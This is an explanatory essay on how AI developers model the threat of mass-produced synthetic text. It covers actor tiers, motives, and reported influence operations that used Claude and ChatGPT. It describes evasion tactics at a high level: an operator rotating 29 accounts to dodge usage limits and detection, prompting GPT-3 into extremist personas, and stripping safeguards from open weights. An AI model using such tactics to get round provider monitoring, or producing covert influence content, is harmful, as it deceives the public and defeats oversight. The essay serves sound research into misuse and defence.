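# Mass-produced synthetic text: how developers assess the threat and the motives of those who misuse it

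## What a threat model for synthetic text contains

Synthetic text is text written by a language model. Its misuse became a practical question for AI developers in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Since then, developers and academics have tried to work out how large that danger is, using tools borrowed mostly from computer security and the study of propaganda.

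### Language models and access to them

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing; GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages, as OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and predicts again. In symbols, the model gives a text of N words the probability

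p(x₁, …, x_N) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one word given all the earlier ones. (In practice the units are often parts of words.) Because the choice of each word involves some chance, one instruction can yield a thousand different texts. For the same reason, nobody can be sure that the next one will make sense.

Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on examples of one kind of text. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews for a chosen star rating and product category. Fine-tuning usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The paper introduced GPT-3, GPT-2's larger successor, and found that it could often perform a task without fine-tuning if the request included an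 instruction and a handful of examples. That lowers the skill an abuser needs, because writing instructions is easier than training a model.

People get access to a model in two main ways. The developer can keep the model on its own computers and let customers send requests and receive text, either on a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the requests. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that an API lets the developer track what customers do and restrict who can use the model. Alternatively, the developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download these open weights and run the model without the developer's supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that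 the developer cannot recall open weights and that users can remove safeguards from them more easily.

Open models trail the best closed ones slightly. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an estimate of six months to a year, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag at "only several months". If a commercial service refuses to help someone, they can therefore use a slightly less capable open model instead. Whether that hinders them depends on the task.

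### From a list of uses to a threat model

When it announced GPT-2, OpenAI named four malicious uses that it could imagine:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating the production of abusive or faked content for social media
- automating the production of spam and phishing content

OpenAI left the list open, adding that there might be applications it could not yet anticipate. The entries differ in kind. A news article is a genre, while impersonation is a deception that can turn up in any genre, and the last two entries are about automating what people already did by hand. The list covers only uses, and leaves out who would do these things, what they would gain, and how much damage would follow.

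A threat model states who might misuse a system, by what means, for what reason and with what effect. The term comes from computer security. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) applied it to machine-written news in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, a few months after OpenAI's announcement. They describe the practice as "identifying potential threats and vulnerabilities from an adversary's point of view" and looking for countermeasures. To study the problem, they built Grover, a model that writes a whole news article to match a given headline, date and publication.

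One threat model is a game between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary wants to produce fake stories that are viral or persuasive, to earn advertising money or spread propaganda, and the stories must look real to both human readers and the verifier. The verifier tries to distinguish real stories from fake ones. It has unlimited genuine news to learn from but only a few fakes by any particular adversary, because platforms obtain those mainly by catching and blocking accounts. The model is precise enough to test in a laboratory, but it covers only deliberately false news articles in text. It leaves out the cost of producing them and the work of finding them an audience.

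Many assessments are vaguer than this. Zhang complains that developers who evaluate a model before release routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated. The complaint is about weapons and cyberattacks, but it largely applies to text too. If one team has a bored teenager in mind and another a government department, they can reach opposite conclusions from the same test of the same model without either being wrong.

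### Likelihood, impact and the three factors of the GPT-3 paper

In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues use a more general framework from traditional security work. The analyst identifies threats and their potential impacts, assesses how likely they are, and treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. An unlikely event that would do serious harm may therefore rank above one more junk email, which is almost certain but nearly harmless. Within this framework, they discuss three factors: potential misuse applications, threat actors and external incentive structures.

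The misuse applications include any socially harmful activity that relies on generating text. Brown and colleagues mention misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and pretexting, which means inventing a story to win a victim's trust. Many of these activities are limited by the need for people who can write well enough, who are slow and cost money. A model that writes acceptably would ease that constraint on all of them at once.

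Threat actors are the people who might misuse synthetic text. The paper sorts them by skill and resources, from amateurs to state-backed groups with long-term agendas.

External incentive structures are the features of a method that make it attractive to any of these actors, whatever their aims. Brown and colleagues observe that phishing is popular with all of them because it takes little money and effort and yields a lot. Ease of use also matters, and they saw unreliable output as an obstacle. Suppose a social media bot writes sensibly 99% of the time and produces gibberish the other 1%. If it writes 10,000 messages, about 100 will be nonsense, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so a person has to read all 10,000 to remove them. This limits how far the operation can grow. A spammer may tolerate a hundred garbled posts, although someone running a carefully built false identity probably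 can't risk even one.

Two of the three factors, actors and incentives, bear mainly on likelihood, and the paper covers impact in much less depth. It lists harmful activities but doesn't estimate how much harm a better model would add to any of them, and it doesn't quantify likelihood either. The framework therefore works as a checklist, from which Brown and colleagues draw a forecast. They suspected that researchers would eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious actors more than GPT-3 did.

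### One text, several kinds of misuse

The names for these misuses overlap in everyday speech, and an invented example helps to separate them. A short post with a link appears under a local news story: "My kids have been ill every week since the town changed its water supplier, and the council won't discuss it. Please read this before you pour another glass."

| Who posts it, and why | Name |
|---|---|
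| A seller of water filters puts it under thousands of unrelated stories; the link leads to a shop | Spam |
| A thief posts it; the link opens a copy of the water company's login page and collects passwords | Phishing |
| Someone who knows that the water is clean wants to frighten the town | Disinformation |
| A political party runs twenty accounts in the names of invented residents, to turn voters against the council | Influence operation |
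| The rival supplier pays an agency to post 300 versions in a week, so that the town appears to be in revolt | Astroturfing |

A worried parent might also post it in good faith, making it ordinary speech, or misinformation if the parent has the facts wrong. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) defines disinformation as false information created to mislead, and misinformation as false information created without that intent.

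In the other categories, whether the text is true matters less than one might expect. Goldstein and colleagues define an influence operation as any covert or deceptive attempt to sway the opinions of a target audience, whether the message is true or false and whoever spreads it. If the water really were making children ill, the party with its twenty invented residents would still be running an influence operation. Astroturfing deceives people about how many others hold a view. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that false "majority opinions" are arguably the biggest disinformation risk from language models, and they point to the many automated submissions to a US government consultation on net neutrality in 2017, before models of this kind were in general use.

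One campaign can fall under several of these names. The rival supplier's 300 posts are both astroturfing and an influence operation, and they are also disinformation if the agency knows the water is clean.

The words of the post are identical in every row of the table, which makes it hard to stop misuse by inspecting text. A request for a message in the voice of an anxious parent could come from a novelist or from someone planning to deceive. Weidinger and colleagues give a similar example, a prompt for an email in the voice of a famous journalist, which might be used for entertainment or a scam. Investigators of influence operations address this difficulty by examining the actors, their behaviour and the content separately. Goldstein and colleagues explain that any one of these may be authentic even when the campaign as a whole is manipulative.

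### Misuse by volume and the manipulation of one person

Misuse under any of these names can target many people or just one. Some misuse is profitable only in bulk. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report from OpenAI and its research partners, calls spam and phishing "high-volume/low-yield operations". Other misuse targets a chosen person, such as a particular accountant or a widow with savings.

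A little arithmetic shows why the two need separate treatment. Say that an operator sends n messages, that each costs c to write and deliver, that a fraction p of the recipients do what the operator wants, and that each success is worth v. The gain is then

n × (p × v − c)

and the operation pays only if c is smaller than p × v. Take a spammer who sells to one recipient in 100,000 and makes $20 on the sale. Each message has to cost less than a fiftieth of a cent. Now take a fraudster with a one-in-ten chance of getting $50,000 out of a single victim. That attempt is worth making at any cost up to $5,000, which would pay for days of a skilled writer's time. (The figures are invented; only the gap between them matters.)

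A language model therefore helps the two operators differently. It helps the spammer by reducing c, but there may be little left to reduce if everyone gets the same template. The saving is larger when the messages must differ, as when they are meant to sound like 300 different residents. The cost of writing hardly matters to the fraudster, who benefits if the model raises p. Weidinger and colleagues make a similar argument about scam emails. Because mass email was already cheap to send, they expected the gain to come from text that is more personal and more convincing, or from a program that keeps a conversation going. The calculation is harder for propaganda, because v is not an amount of money and p is very difficult to observe.

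The distinction between the two may disappear. When Weidinger and colleagues wrote, most scams opened with an automated message and passed to a human once the victim answered. If a model can handle the first several replies, it can pick out gullible people before a human gets involved, and the fraudster can then give thousands of people something like the attention that one used to receive.

Until that happens widely, evidence about one kind of misuse is weak evidence about the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It collects many experiments in which people changed their views after reading a model's text or talking with the model. Those experiments bear on p for a person who is already paying attention, whereas someone who posts in bulk has to get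 that attention first.

### The questions on which the threat depends

Goldstein and colleagues break an influence operation that uses a language model into four requirements: somebody has built a suitable model, the propagandist has access to it, the propagandist can distribute the output, and the output affects the people it reaches. A defender can try to block any of the four, so they sort countermeasures by the requirement each one targets. A similar sequence of five questions can be used to judge how serious the threat is, for spam as well as propaganda.

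A threat model for synthetic text covers four questions: whether someone wants to misuse it, whether the text is good enough for the purpose, whether it saves money compared with how that person works now, and whether it reaches people. A "no" to any of these is enough to keep the harm small, so a startling sample of machine-written prose, which bears on the second question, does little by itself to establish a threat. Reach is a separate question because getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

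The answers affect one another. Goldstein and colleagues expect cheaper text to attract actors who would not otherwise have bothered, so the cost of text can affect who wants to misuse it. Purpose also determines how good the writing must be, since an operator who only wants to distract people from an inconvenient story can use worse writing than one who wants to convince them.

The fifth question is whether the developer's choices change any of this. A developer can withhold a model, offer it only as a monitored service, or train it to refuse certain requests. As a safety measure, each is worth doing only to the extent that it leaves abusers worse off than they would otherwise be. Specialists use "uplift" for how much more an actor can do with a model than with the means already available, and "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds to what already exists.

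Both depend on the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave the risk from existing non-AI technology as its example of a baseline; the 2026 edition also counts existing models. A new model may add a great deal of risk compared with a room of paid writers, but almost none compared with a free model that is six months older. A developer who always compares with the latest rival can therefore find every release harmless while the total danger grows. OpenAI met a version of this problem in 2019. It knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result, but it hoped that holding the model back would reduce the number of organisations that might do so at first and allow some time for discussion.

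## Who the actors are: skill, resources and visibility

How likely misuse is depends partly on what the people who might attempt it are able to do. In their 2019 report on the release of GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into three tiers, in ascending order of skill and resources:

- low-skilled actors with few resources, who may have an ideological motive or may simply be curious about what they can do
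- people with some resources who can program reasonably well and are prepared to make a harmful product, such as a tool for web spam
- advanced persistent threats (APTs), the security industry's name for highly skilled, well-resourced groups with a long-term agenda, often with a state behind them

The tiers describe means and leave aims open, since money, politics or a wish to cause confusion can motivate people in any of them.

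Unskilled people can do damage. Microsoft's chatbot Tay talked to people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. Internet trolls sent it offensive phrases until it posted offensive messages itself, and Microsoft withdrew it. GPT-2 did not learn from its users, so the same tactic was unlikely to work on it, although people could still feed it malicious requests.

Within months of GPT-2's first release, some programmers with moderate skills had connected it to Reddit and the chat service Discord and shared their code. Solaiman and colleagues saw a high potential for abuse there because many malicious groups organise on such sites, but they expected it would take time to turn these connections into a working operation. They thought advanced persistent threats (APTs) were the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2. OpenAI knew least about APTs and left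 tracking them mainly to governments and specialist companies.

### What OpenAI saw in 2019 and 2020

People in the two lower tiers often plan in public, so OpenAI's staff read websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They also talked to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence.

Solaiman and colleagues found forum users talking about misusing GPT-2, but nobody doing it. They attributed the talk to press coverage of the original announcement, and it had died down by mid-May 2019, when OpenAI released a larger version of the model. The users involved showed little understanding of machine learning, and only a few set out explicit plans. By November, when OpenAI published the full model, forum users had discussed using it for spam and phishing, but the researchers had seen no code or documentation that would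 bring this closer. They concluded that threats from the lower tiers were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

OpenAI's researchers repeated the exercise for GPT-3 in 2020, this time monitoring forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. They found fewer experiments than in the spring of 2019 and no successful deployments. Discussion again followed media coverage. They reached the same conclusion about low- and mid-skilled actors, but cautioned that a large improvement in reliability could change it.

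APTs seldom discuss their operations openly, so the researchers consulted professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had noticed no change since GPT-2 appeared in the kinds of operation that might benefit from a language model. They also doubted that the technology was worth a large investment yet. Nobody had convincingly shown that it was much better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling a model's output were at a very early stage.

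### How much an empty search proves

Failing to find misuse is informative only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose that a group is as likely as not to be using a language model, and that if it is, the monitors will notice with probability d. If they look and see nothing, the probability that the group is using a model falls from one half to

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

As illustrative guesses, d might be 0.8 for forum users who like to boast and 0.05 for an intelligence agency. The probability then drops to about 17% for the forum users but only to 49% for the agency. An empty search is therefore fairly good evidence about the forum users but almost no evidence about the agency.

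Solaiman and colleagues mostly kept within these limits. They reduced their estimate only for the lower tiers, warned that sophisticated criminals or states might be operating undetected, and noted that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

The developers' inference is less reliable for programmers in the middle tier. The monitoring relied on public discussion as an early sign of private development, but someone who can build a spam tool and hopes to profit from it has good reason to keep quiet. The forum users' weak grasp of machine learning may mean that abusers in general lacked skill, or only that the skilled ones were not posting.

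The analysts' evidence on APTs has a different weakness. If a propaganda office replaces some of its writers with a model and posts text of similar quality through the same accounts, an outsider may see no change. Analysts would therefore report "no discernible difference" whether nobody had adopted the technology or somebody had adopted it quietly. Their argument about incentives, that models offered too little advantage over existing methods, was probably the better reason to doubt that APTs had adopted them.

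### What Middlebury tested

Monitoring forums shows only what people have already tried. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism wanted to know what a poorly funded extremist could achieve. The institute expected language models to become one of extremists' main tools for spreading information, reasoning that radical communities are among the earliest to adopt new technology.

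Its GPT-2 study, which Solaiman and colleagues printed as an appendix, covered four ideologies: white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. For each, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on texts such as mass shooters' manifestos, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, or works by Lenin and Mao. They then used each copy to generate about 50 passages from the same neutral opening phrase, and several dozen more without one.

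The researchers had no reliable way to score a text's ideology, so they looked instead at which words were most distinctive of each model's output and whether software that sorts texts by topic would separate the four sets. Both measures suggested that the models had picked up the ideology of their sources, though in one version of the sorting the white-supremacist texts formed no obvious topic.

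The models also made mistakes that a recruiter would have had to catch. The white-supremacist model produced a passage urging the left to destroy Christianity. The researchers traced this to the manifesto of the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had set out arguments against Christianity to refute them.

McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, repeated the test on the larger GPT-3 after OpenAI gave them access. GPT-2 had needed 10 to 12 hours of fine-tuning on a modest rented computer, chosen to match the means of a group without a state sponsor, and could then write only in the style of a manifesto. GPT-3 needed no fine-tuning. It gave neutral and mostly accurate answers about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, but after they showed it three sample answers written from a believer's point of view, it answered the same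 questions like a believer. It could also imitate a conversation among several members of a neo-Nazi forum and write understandable extremist comments in Russian, though with more grammatical errors than in English. To limit cherry-picking, they printed only results from their first or second attempt.

Actors in the lowest tier could now do work that had previously required a middle-tier actor, as long as someone else hosted the model. McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's safeguards strong. They worried more about copies of GPT-3 without those safeguards, which they thought people were likely to misuse successfully.

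That forecast goes further than their experiment supports. The experimenters were specialists in extremism, who know what a convincing imitation looks like, and no extremist or potential recruit judged the output. McGuffie and Newhouse recommended surveying readers, and said that extremists' habitual distrust might make synthetic text less effective. Few others took up the subject at the time. *Artificial intelligence and extremism*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found no other work that had seriously considered the risk.

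Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes nine influence operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them worked for governments, state media, private firms, domestic political causes and an opposition movement in exile. None of the nine involved groups like the Islamic State or the neo-Nazi forums. But Anthropic published its most notable and novel cases, which may not be typical. Extremists who expect a commercial service to refuse their requests can also run an open model instead.

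### One operator in Gaibandha

One of the nine cases, which Anthropic labelled GTG-54006, bears directly on what a person with few resources can now do. One person in Gaibandha District, in rural northern Bangladesh, used Claude to invent news in Bengali that favoured the Awami League and attacked its opponents. The party had lost power in the uprising of July 2024. The operator, who wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", wrote for the party's rural supporters, especially those who could not read well, and wanted the stories to be simple enough for villagers to follow.

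A program sent requests to Claude, each of which returned a fixed batch of 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 picture descriptions, probably for another company's model to draw. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 picture descriptions, equivalent to a hundred batches. The text then passed through a series of online folders and became audio and video for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. A second program scheduled uploads to YouTube a month ahead. Once the operator had set up the system, it ran with very little supervision.

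The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, an average of roughly 50 headlines per account, to get around usage limits and avoid detection. Anthropic found videos matching the output on several channels but couldn't identify all the channels involved. It found no evidence that the material had spread beyond those channels and no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

Solaiman and colleagues predicted something close to this in 2019. Getting convincing messages out of a model consistently took a lot of human oversight at the time. They reasoned that this difficulty gave somebody an incentive to build an easy public interface that would let people without skills produce synthetic text at scale. They compared such an interface to an app for making deepfakes and to LOIC, a program that lets a novice help flood a website with traffic until it fails. They called the threat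 substantial but could not say when it would arrive.

OpenAI built an easy interface within a year, so the comparison with LOIC fits poorly in one respect. LOIC runs on the attacker's own computer, where nobody else can switch it off, whereas the operator in Gaibandha depended on a company that objected to the work and closed the accounts. The operator could have avoided much of the effort of rotating 29 accounts by using a tool made for abusers or an open model. The prediction was right about oversight, the need for which had almost disappeared.

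It's less clear that this operator was unskilled. Someone had to write the programs that collected the batches and queued the videos, and in 2019 being able to do that would have put a person in the middle tier. The operator may have been a competent programmer, or may have had a model write the code, as others do. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that ran a network of invented personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. If a model can supply the product as well as the text, the distinction between the two lower tiers is no longer much use to an assessor.

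### Does sophistication still identify the actor?

In the part of their report on cyberattacks, Anthropic's investigators write that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". One of their examples is a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. They judge that such campaigns would until recently have required a team, and that intent now separates criminals from state agencies better than skill does.

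The argument applies only partly to text. Models now supply much of the expertise once needed to find flaws in a network and write tools to exploit them, but making up a headline never took comparable expertise. Governments had an advantage over individuals because they could pay more writers, work in more languages and coordinate the work better. Models have reduced this advantage too. Anthropic judges that individual employees of Russian state media used Claude to produce far more than they could have alone, and that officials of Iranian propaganda bodies used it for planning documents that would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

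The volume and polish of the text are therefore poor guides to who is behind it. Three of the nine operations came to Anthropic's attention as the work of one person at a keyboard:

| Operation | What one person did with Claude | Backing |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, in favour of the Awami League | Invented news in fixed batches for online video | None found |
| Kenya, in favour of the government | Wrote posts in batches of exactly 50 to look like the views of ordinary citizens, and used the same method to advertise shops | None identified; plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition |
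| United Arab Emirates, against the Muslim Brotherhood | Wrote reports for a front organisation and testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, and ran about 300 fake influencer accounts | UAE government officials, with high confidence |

All three would be in the same tier if ranked by number of people or posts, but one of them worked for a state. Unlike the other two, that operator used money for a network of accounts and people who might speak at the United Nations, neither of which a model can supply. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic also had resources beyond the model, using Claude to prepare scripts and a local radio station to broadcast them daily. Skill matters less than it did in 2019, but resources still separate the actors when they need to get their text to an audience. Private firms that sell influence blur the tiers further, because a small agency can work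 with a government's budget.

Anthropic learned who the state-backed users were from details they disclosed, not from the quality of the writing. The Iranians concealed their location with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, but named their employers and job titles while talking to Claude. The operator working for the UAE had stored instructions that listed senior officials as the intended readers.

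### Who remains out of sight

These disclosures reached investigators because developers can now monitor their own services. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so in 2019 OpenAI could only read forums where abusers might discuss what they were doing. It could monitor the use of later models through its own service. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reports that OpenAI closed accounts it had linked to such operations. State-backed groups, once the hardest to observe, now account for many of the published cases.

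Capable groups are visible to a developer only if they use its service, and they don't have to. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the politician who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. A couple of weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Investigators found matching hashtags and cartoons online.

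Other reports by the same user described a much larger programme to silence critics of the Chinese government, with 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere, thousands of fake accounts, and open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the programme's own machines. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but its investigators found online activity that matched parts of it. The posts they found did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. If the user had edited the reports by hand, the company might have learned nothing about the programme from its own records.

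In a similar case in October 2026, Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses, which exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). They had created a fake research centre for Latin America. Much of what it published seemed to be original research by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. A search for synthetic text would have missed that material because people had written it.

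How visible an actor is to developers now depends less on the actor's skill and resources than on whose computer runs the model. A careful amateur who runs an open model on their own computer may leave no evidence for a developer to find. A programme with hundreds of staff can also run its own models, but a developer may still detect it if one employee uses a commercial chatbot for the programme's paperwork.

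## What the actors want: money, politics, disruption, and how motives are inferred

People misuse language models for different reasons, and the reason affects how they work and what would make them stop. In their 2019 report on GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues named three motives: making money, advancing a political agenda, and creating chaos or confusion. An actor could have more than one motive, and the least skilled might just be curious. The report didn't estimate how common each motive was. Researchers have since tried to, and AI developers have described many of the people they caught, but they usually infer the motive from what those people did.

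### Other lists of motives

Two years before the GPT-2 report, Alice Marwick and Rebecca Lewis studied how far-right internet groups and their allies got stories into the American press. Their report for Data & Society, *Media Manipulation and Disinformation Online* (2017), lists ideology, money, and status or attention as the usual motives, and finds that people often have more than one. On Facebook and Twitter, users gain status through likes and shares. On anonymous forums, they show it through slang and in-jokes, and members who fool a newspaper may feel they have gained some control over an institution they distrust. Some trolls also act for the "lulz", the enjoyment of upsetting a victim.

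The 2019 list does not include status as a motive, but status may help explain why forum users OpenAI monitored that year talked about misusing GPT-2 while the press was covering it, then lost interest. People who wanted money or votes would have had less reason to stop when the coverage ended.

In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues, most of them from Google DeepMind or Google's Jigsaw unit, tried to tally the goals of people who misuse generative AI. They collected 191 cases of misuse from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The cases involved images, audio and video as well as text. For each case, they recorded the tactics and, where they could, the goal.

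| Goal | Uses of a tactic | Share | Nearest motive on the 2019 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion manipulation | 66 | 26.5% | Political agenda |
| Monetisation and profit | 51 | 20.5% | Money |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% | Money |
| Research, mostly tests of AI systems for weaknesses | 37 | 14.9% | None, except perhaps curiosity |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% | None |
| Reach (getting a message or brand noticed) | 9 | 3.6% | None |
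| Unclear | 6 | 2.4% | Unknown |
| Subversion | 2 | 0.8% | Chaos, to judge by the name |
| Civil unrest | 1 | 0.4% | Chaos |
| Five other goals | 16 | 6.4% | Various |

The paper describes these percentages as shares of the reported cases, but the table counts tactics. A case involving three tactics is counted three times, so the total is 249 for 191 cases. Opinion manipulation ranks first only because the table lists profit and fraud separately; together they account for 96 uses, or 39%.

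Opinion manipulation is also a different kind of entry from profit, because it describes what someone was trying to do to an audience, and people do that for money as well as from conviction. An advertising agency that fakes public support for a client belongs in both rows. Marchal and colleagues call their reading of motives an "educated guess" based on the context in the reports.

### Motive, intent, message and client

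In the invented water campaign, a rival supplier pays an agency to post 300 versions of a parent's complaint. The agency's motive is its fee, and its intent is to make the town believe that hundreds of residents are angry. The message is about sick children and a secretive council, and the client's aim is to win the water contract. These four things are different but easy to confuse, and an investigator who knows one of them cannot simply deduce the others.

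The best-studied real example predates usable language models. In 2016, people in Veles, a town of about 45,000 in what is now North Macedonia, ran more than a hundred websites about American politics. Most of their stories favoured Donald Trump, and many were false. Anyone judging only by the stories would have thought the owners supported Trump or worked for someone who wanted him to win.

Hughes and Waismel-Manor, in *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election*, found that the people producing fake news in Veles were mainly businesspeople. Hughes went there in 2018 and interviewed three creators of the stories, five other residents and a foreign diplomat. The researchers also paid $797 for the online marketing course that many of the operators had taken in person. Its teacher, Mirko Ceselkoski, told them that some students had started with pages about health and celebrities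 and moved to politics because it earned more. The students tried advertisements against both candidates and found that the ones against Hillary Clinton spread further and made more money. The three creators each reported making about €1,000 a month on top of their other income, in a town where the average monthly wage was $380.

Intent is harder to establish than motive here. BBC News' *The city getting rich from fake news* quotes a young operator, identified as Goran, who made about €1,800 in a month and asked, "Who cares if they are true or false?" Not caring whether a story is true is different from wanting readers to believe a falsehood. If disinformation means false information created to mislead, Goran's articles are a borderline case, although the effect on readers is the same.

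OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018), an investigation by a network of journalists covering organised crime and corruption, suggests that not everyone behind the sites was an apolitical youngster. It traced the town's first site on US politics to Trajche Arsov, a lawyer who described himself as a libertarian and admired the Republican senators Rand Paul and Ted Cruz. He hired American and British writers and worked closely with the two Americans behind the site Liberty Writers News. Data & Society had cited the same pair as an example of people slanting stories for advertising income, which came to more than $40,000 a month. By 2018 one of the two was a Republican candidate for the Nevada State Assembly.

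Yet Arsov also said that he had tried liberal content and dropped it, because he found only ten liberal Facebook groups where he could post for every 100 conservative ones. He may have come to the subject because of his politics and stayed on one side of it because of the money. *From Veles with clicks*, a later article from the Macedonian fact-checking site Truthmeter, reports that local journalists had contacted five other owners in April 2016. Some said they were doing it for fun, some for money, and some because they thought Trump would win.

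The operators could still have had a hidden client. An employee of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts during the campaign, was in Macedonia three months before Arsov registered his site. OCCRP found nothing connecting her to the sites, and Arsov denied any link. Hughes and Waismel-Manor also saw no sign that Russians directed the operators, but could not rule out that Russians had planted stories without the operators' knowledge.

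### Influence for hire

Separating motive from aim is essential when a private firm sells influence operations to clients. Anthropic lists this trade first among the trends in its September 2026 report. The client gets a capability without building it, and can plausibly deny involvement if someone discovers the operation.

One seller was LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, whose operation Anthropic labelled GTG-54002. It ran about 70 invented news sites, each with its own X account. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake commenters promoted them. The agency had Claude write some articles from scratch and rewrite others from genuine journalism. Sometimes Claude turned one news story into versions with opposite slants for different countries, or added politics to a story that had none. Anthropic concluded that the agency's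 political position depended on who was paying.

The evidence against a single ideology is stronger than the evidence about who paid. Anthropic could not confirm any customer's identity. Its best lead is a set of 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which usually supported the government's position on mineral deals and its conflict with Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about that conflict within three minutes of each other. Anthropic suggests that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict, but found no evidence that a government directed the work.

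Those 318 articles are less than 4% of the total. Some of the rest may have been written for other clients or as filler to make the sites look like real newspapers. The agency also designed its articles to help the sites rank higher in search results, which would be equally useful to a client and to a firm that hoped to make money from the sites directly.

The seller's motive is plainer in the Malaysian case, GTG-84005. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a platform for manipulating elections. In its own documents, the company advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", while publicly passing it off as a defence against disinformation. It used Claude to build tools that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and to run about a thousand fake X accounts. It also sought a contract with Malaysia's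 communications regulator, apparently without success.

It is much less clear who wanted what in Malaysia. The operators invented allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations, and somebody asked for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic does not name a client. One on the government's side might have ordered this, or a company might have done it unasked to impress a government.

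The motive behind the platform's fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, is similarly easy to misread. The site reprinted articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without attribution. This could indicate a foreign sponsor, but the articles are also free content for anyone with pages to fill. Arsov explained the stories favourable to Russia on his own site this way.

The lone operator in Kenya, GTG-54004, wrote one set of posts praising the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and another claiming that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Under the name "Elkins Marketer", the operator used the same template word for word to promote retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. The political messages were decided before the operator used Claude to produce many posts that looked spontaneous. Anthropic could not identify a client,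 but notes that agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to promote a story.

Workers further down the chain may not share even the seller's motive. The local researchers at the fake research centre did not know its real purpose. It claimed to study Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India. Antoniuk reports that the Russians running it mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, an aim no one could have guessed from the centre's stated subject.

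### How investigators work back to a motive

A piece of evidence helps to distinguish two motives only if it is more likely under one than under the other. For money and politics, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | money) / P(evidence | politics)

where the odds are those of money against politics. A post praising a Kenyan minister is about as likely to come from a paid marketer as from a loyal supporter. The ratio is close to 1, so the post leaves the odds where they were. The retail promotions are different. If half of all paid marketers would reuse a political template to advertise shops, but only one supporter in fifty would, the ratio is 25. These figures are guesses, and the formula treats the motives as rivals although one person can have both. Still, it explains why an investigator may learn more from a shop advertisement than from a thousand political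 posts.

OpenAI's June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group wrote comments and made images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The other attacked American tariffs and technology policy.

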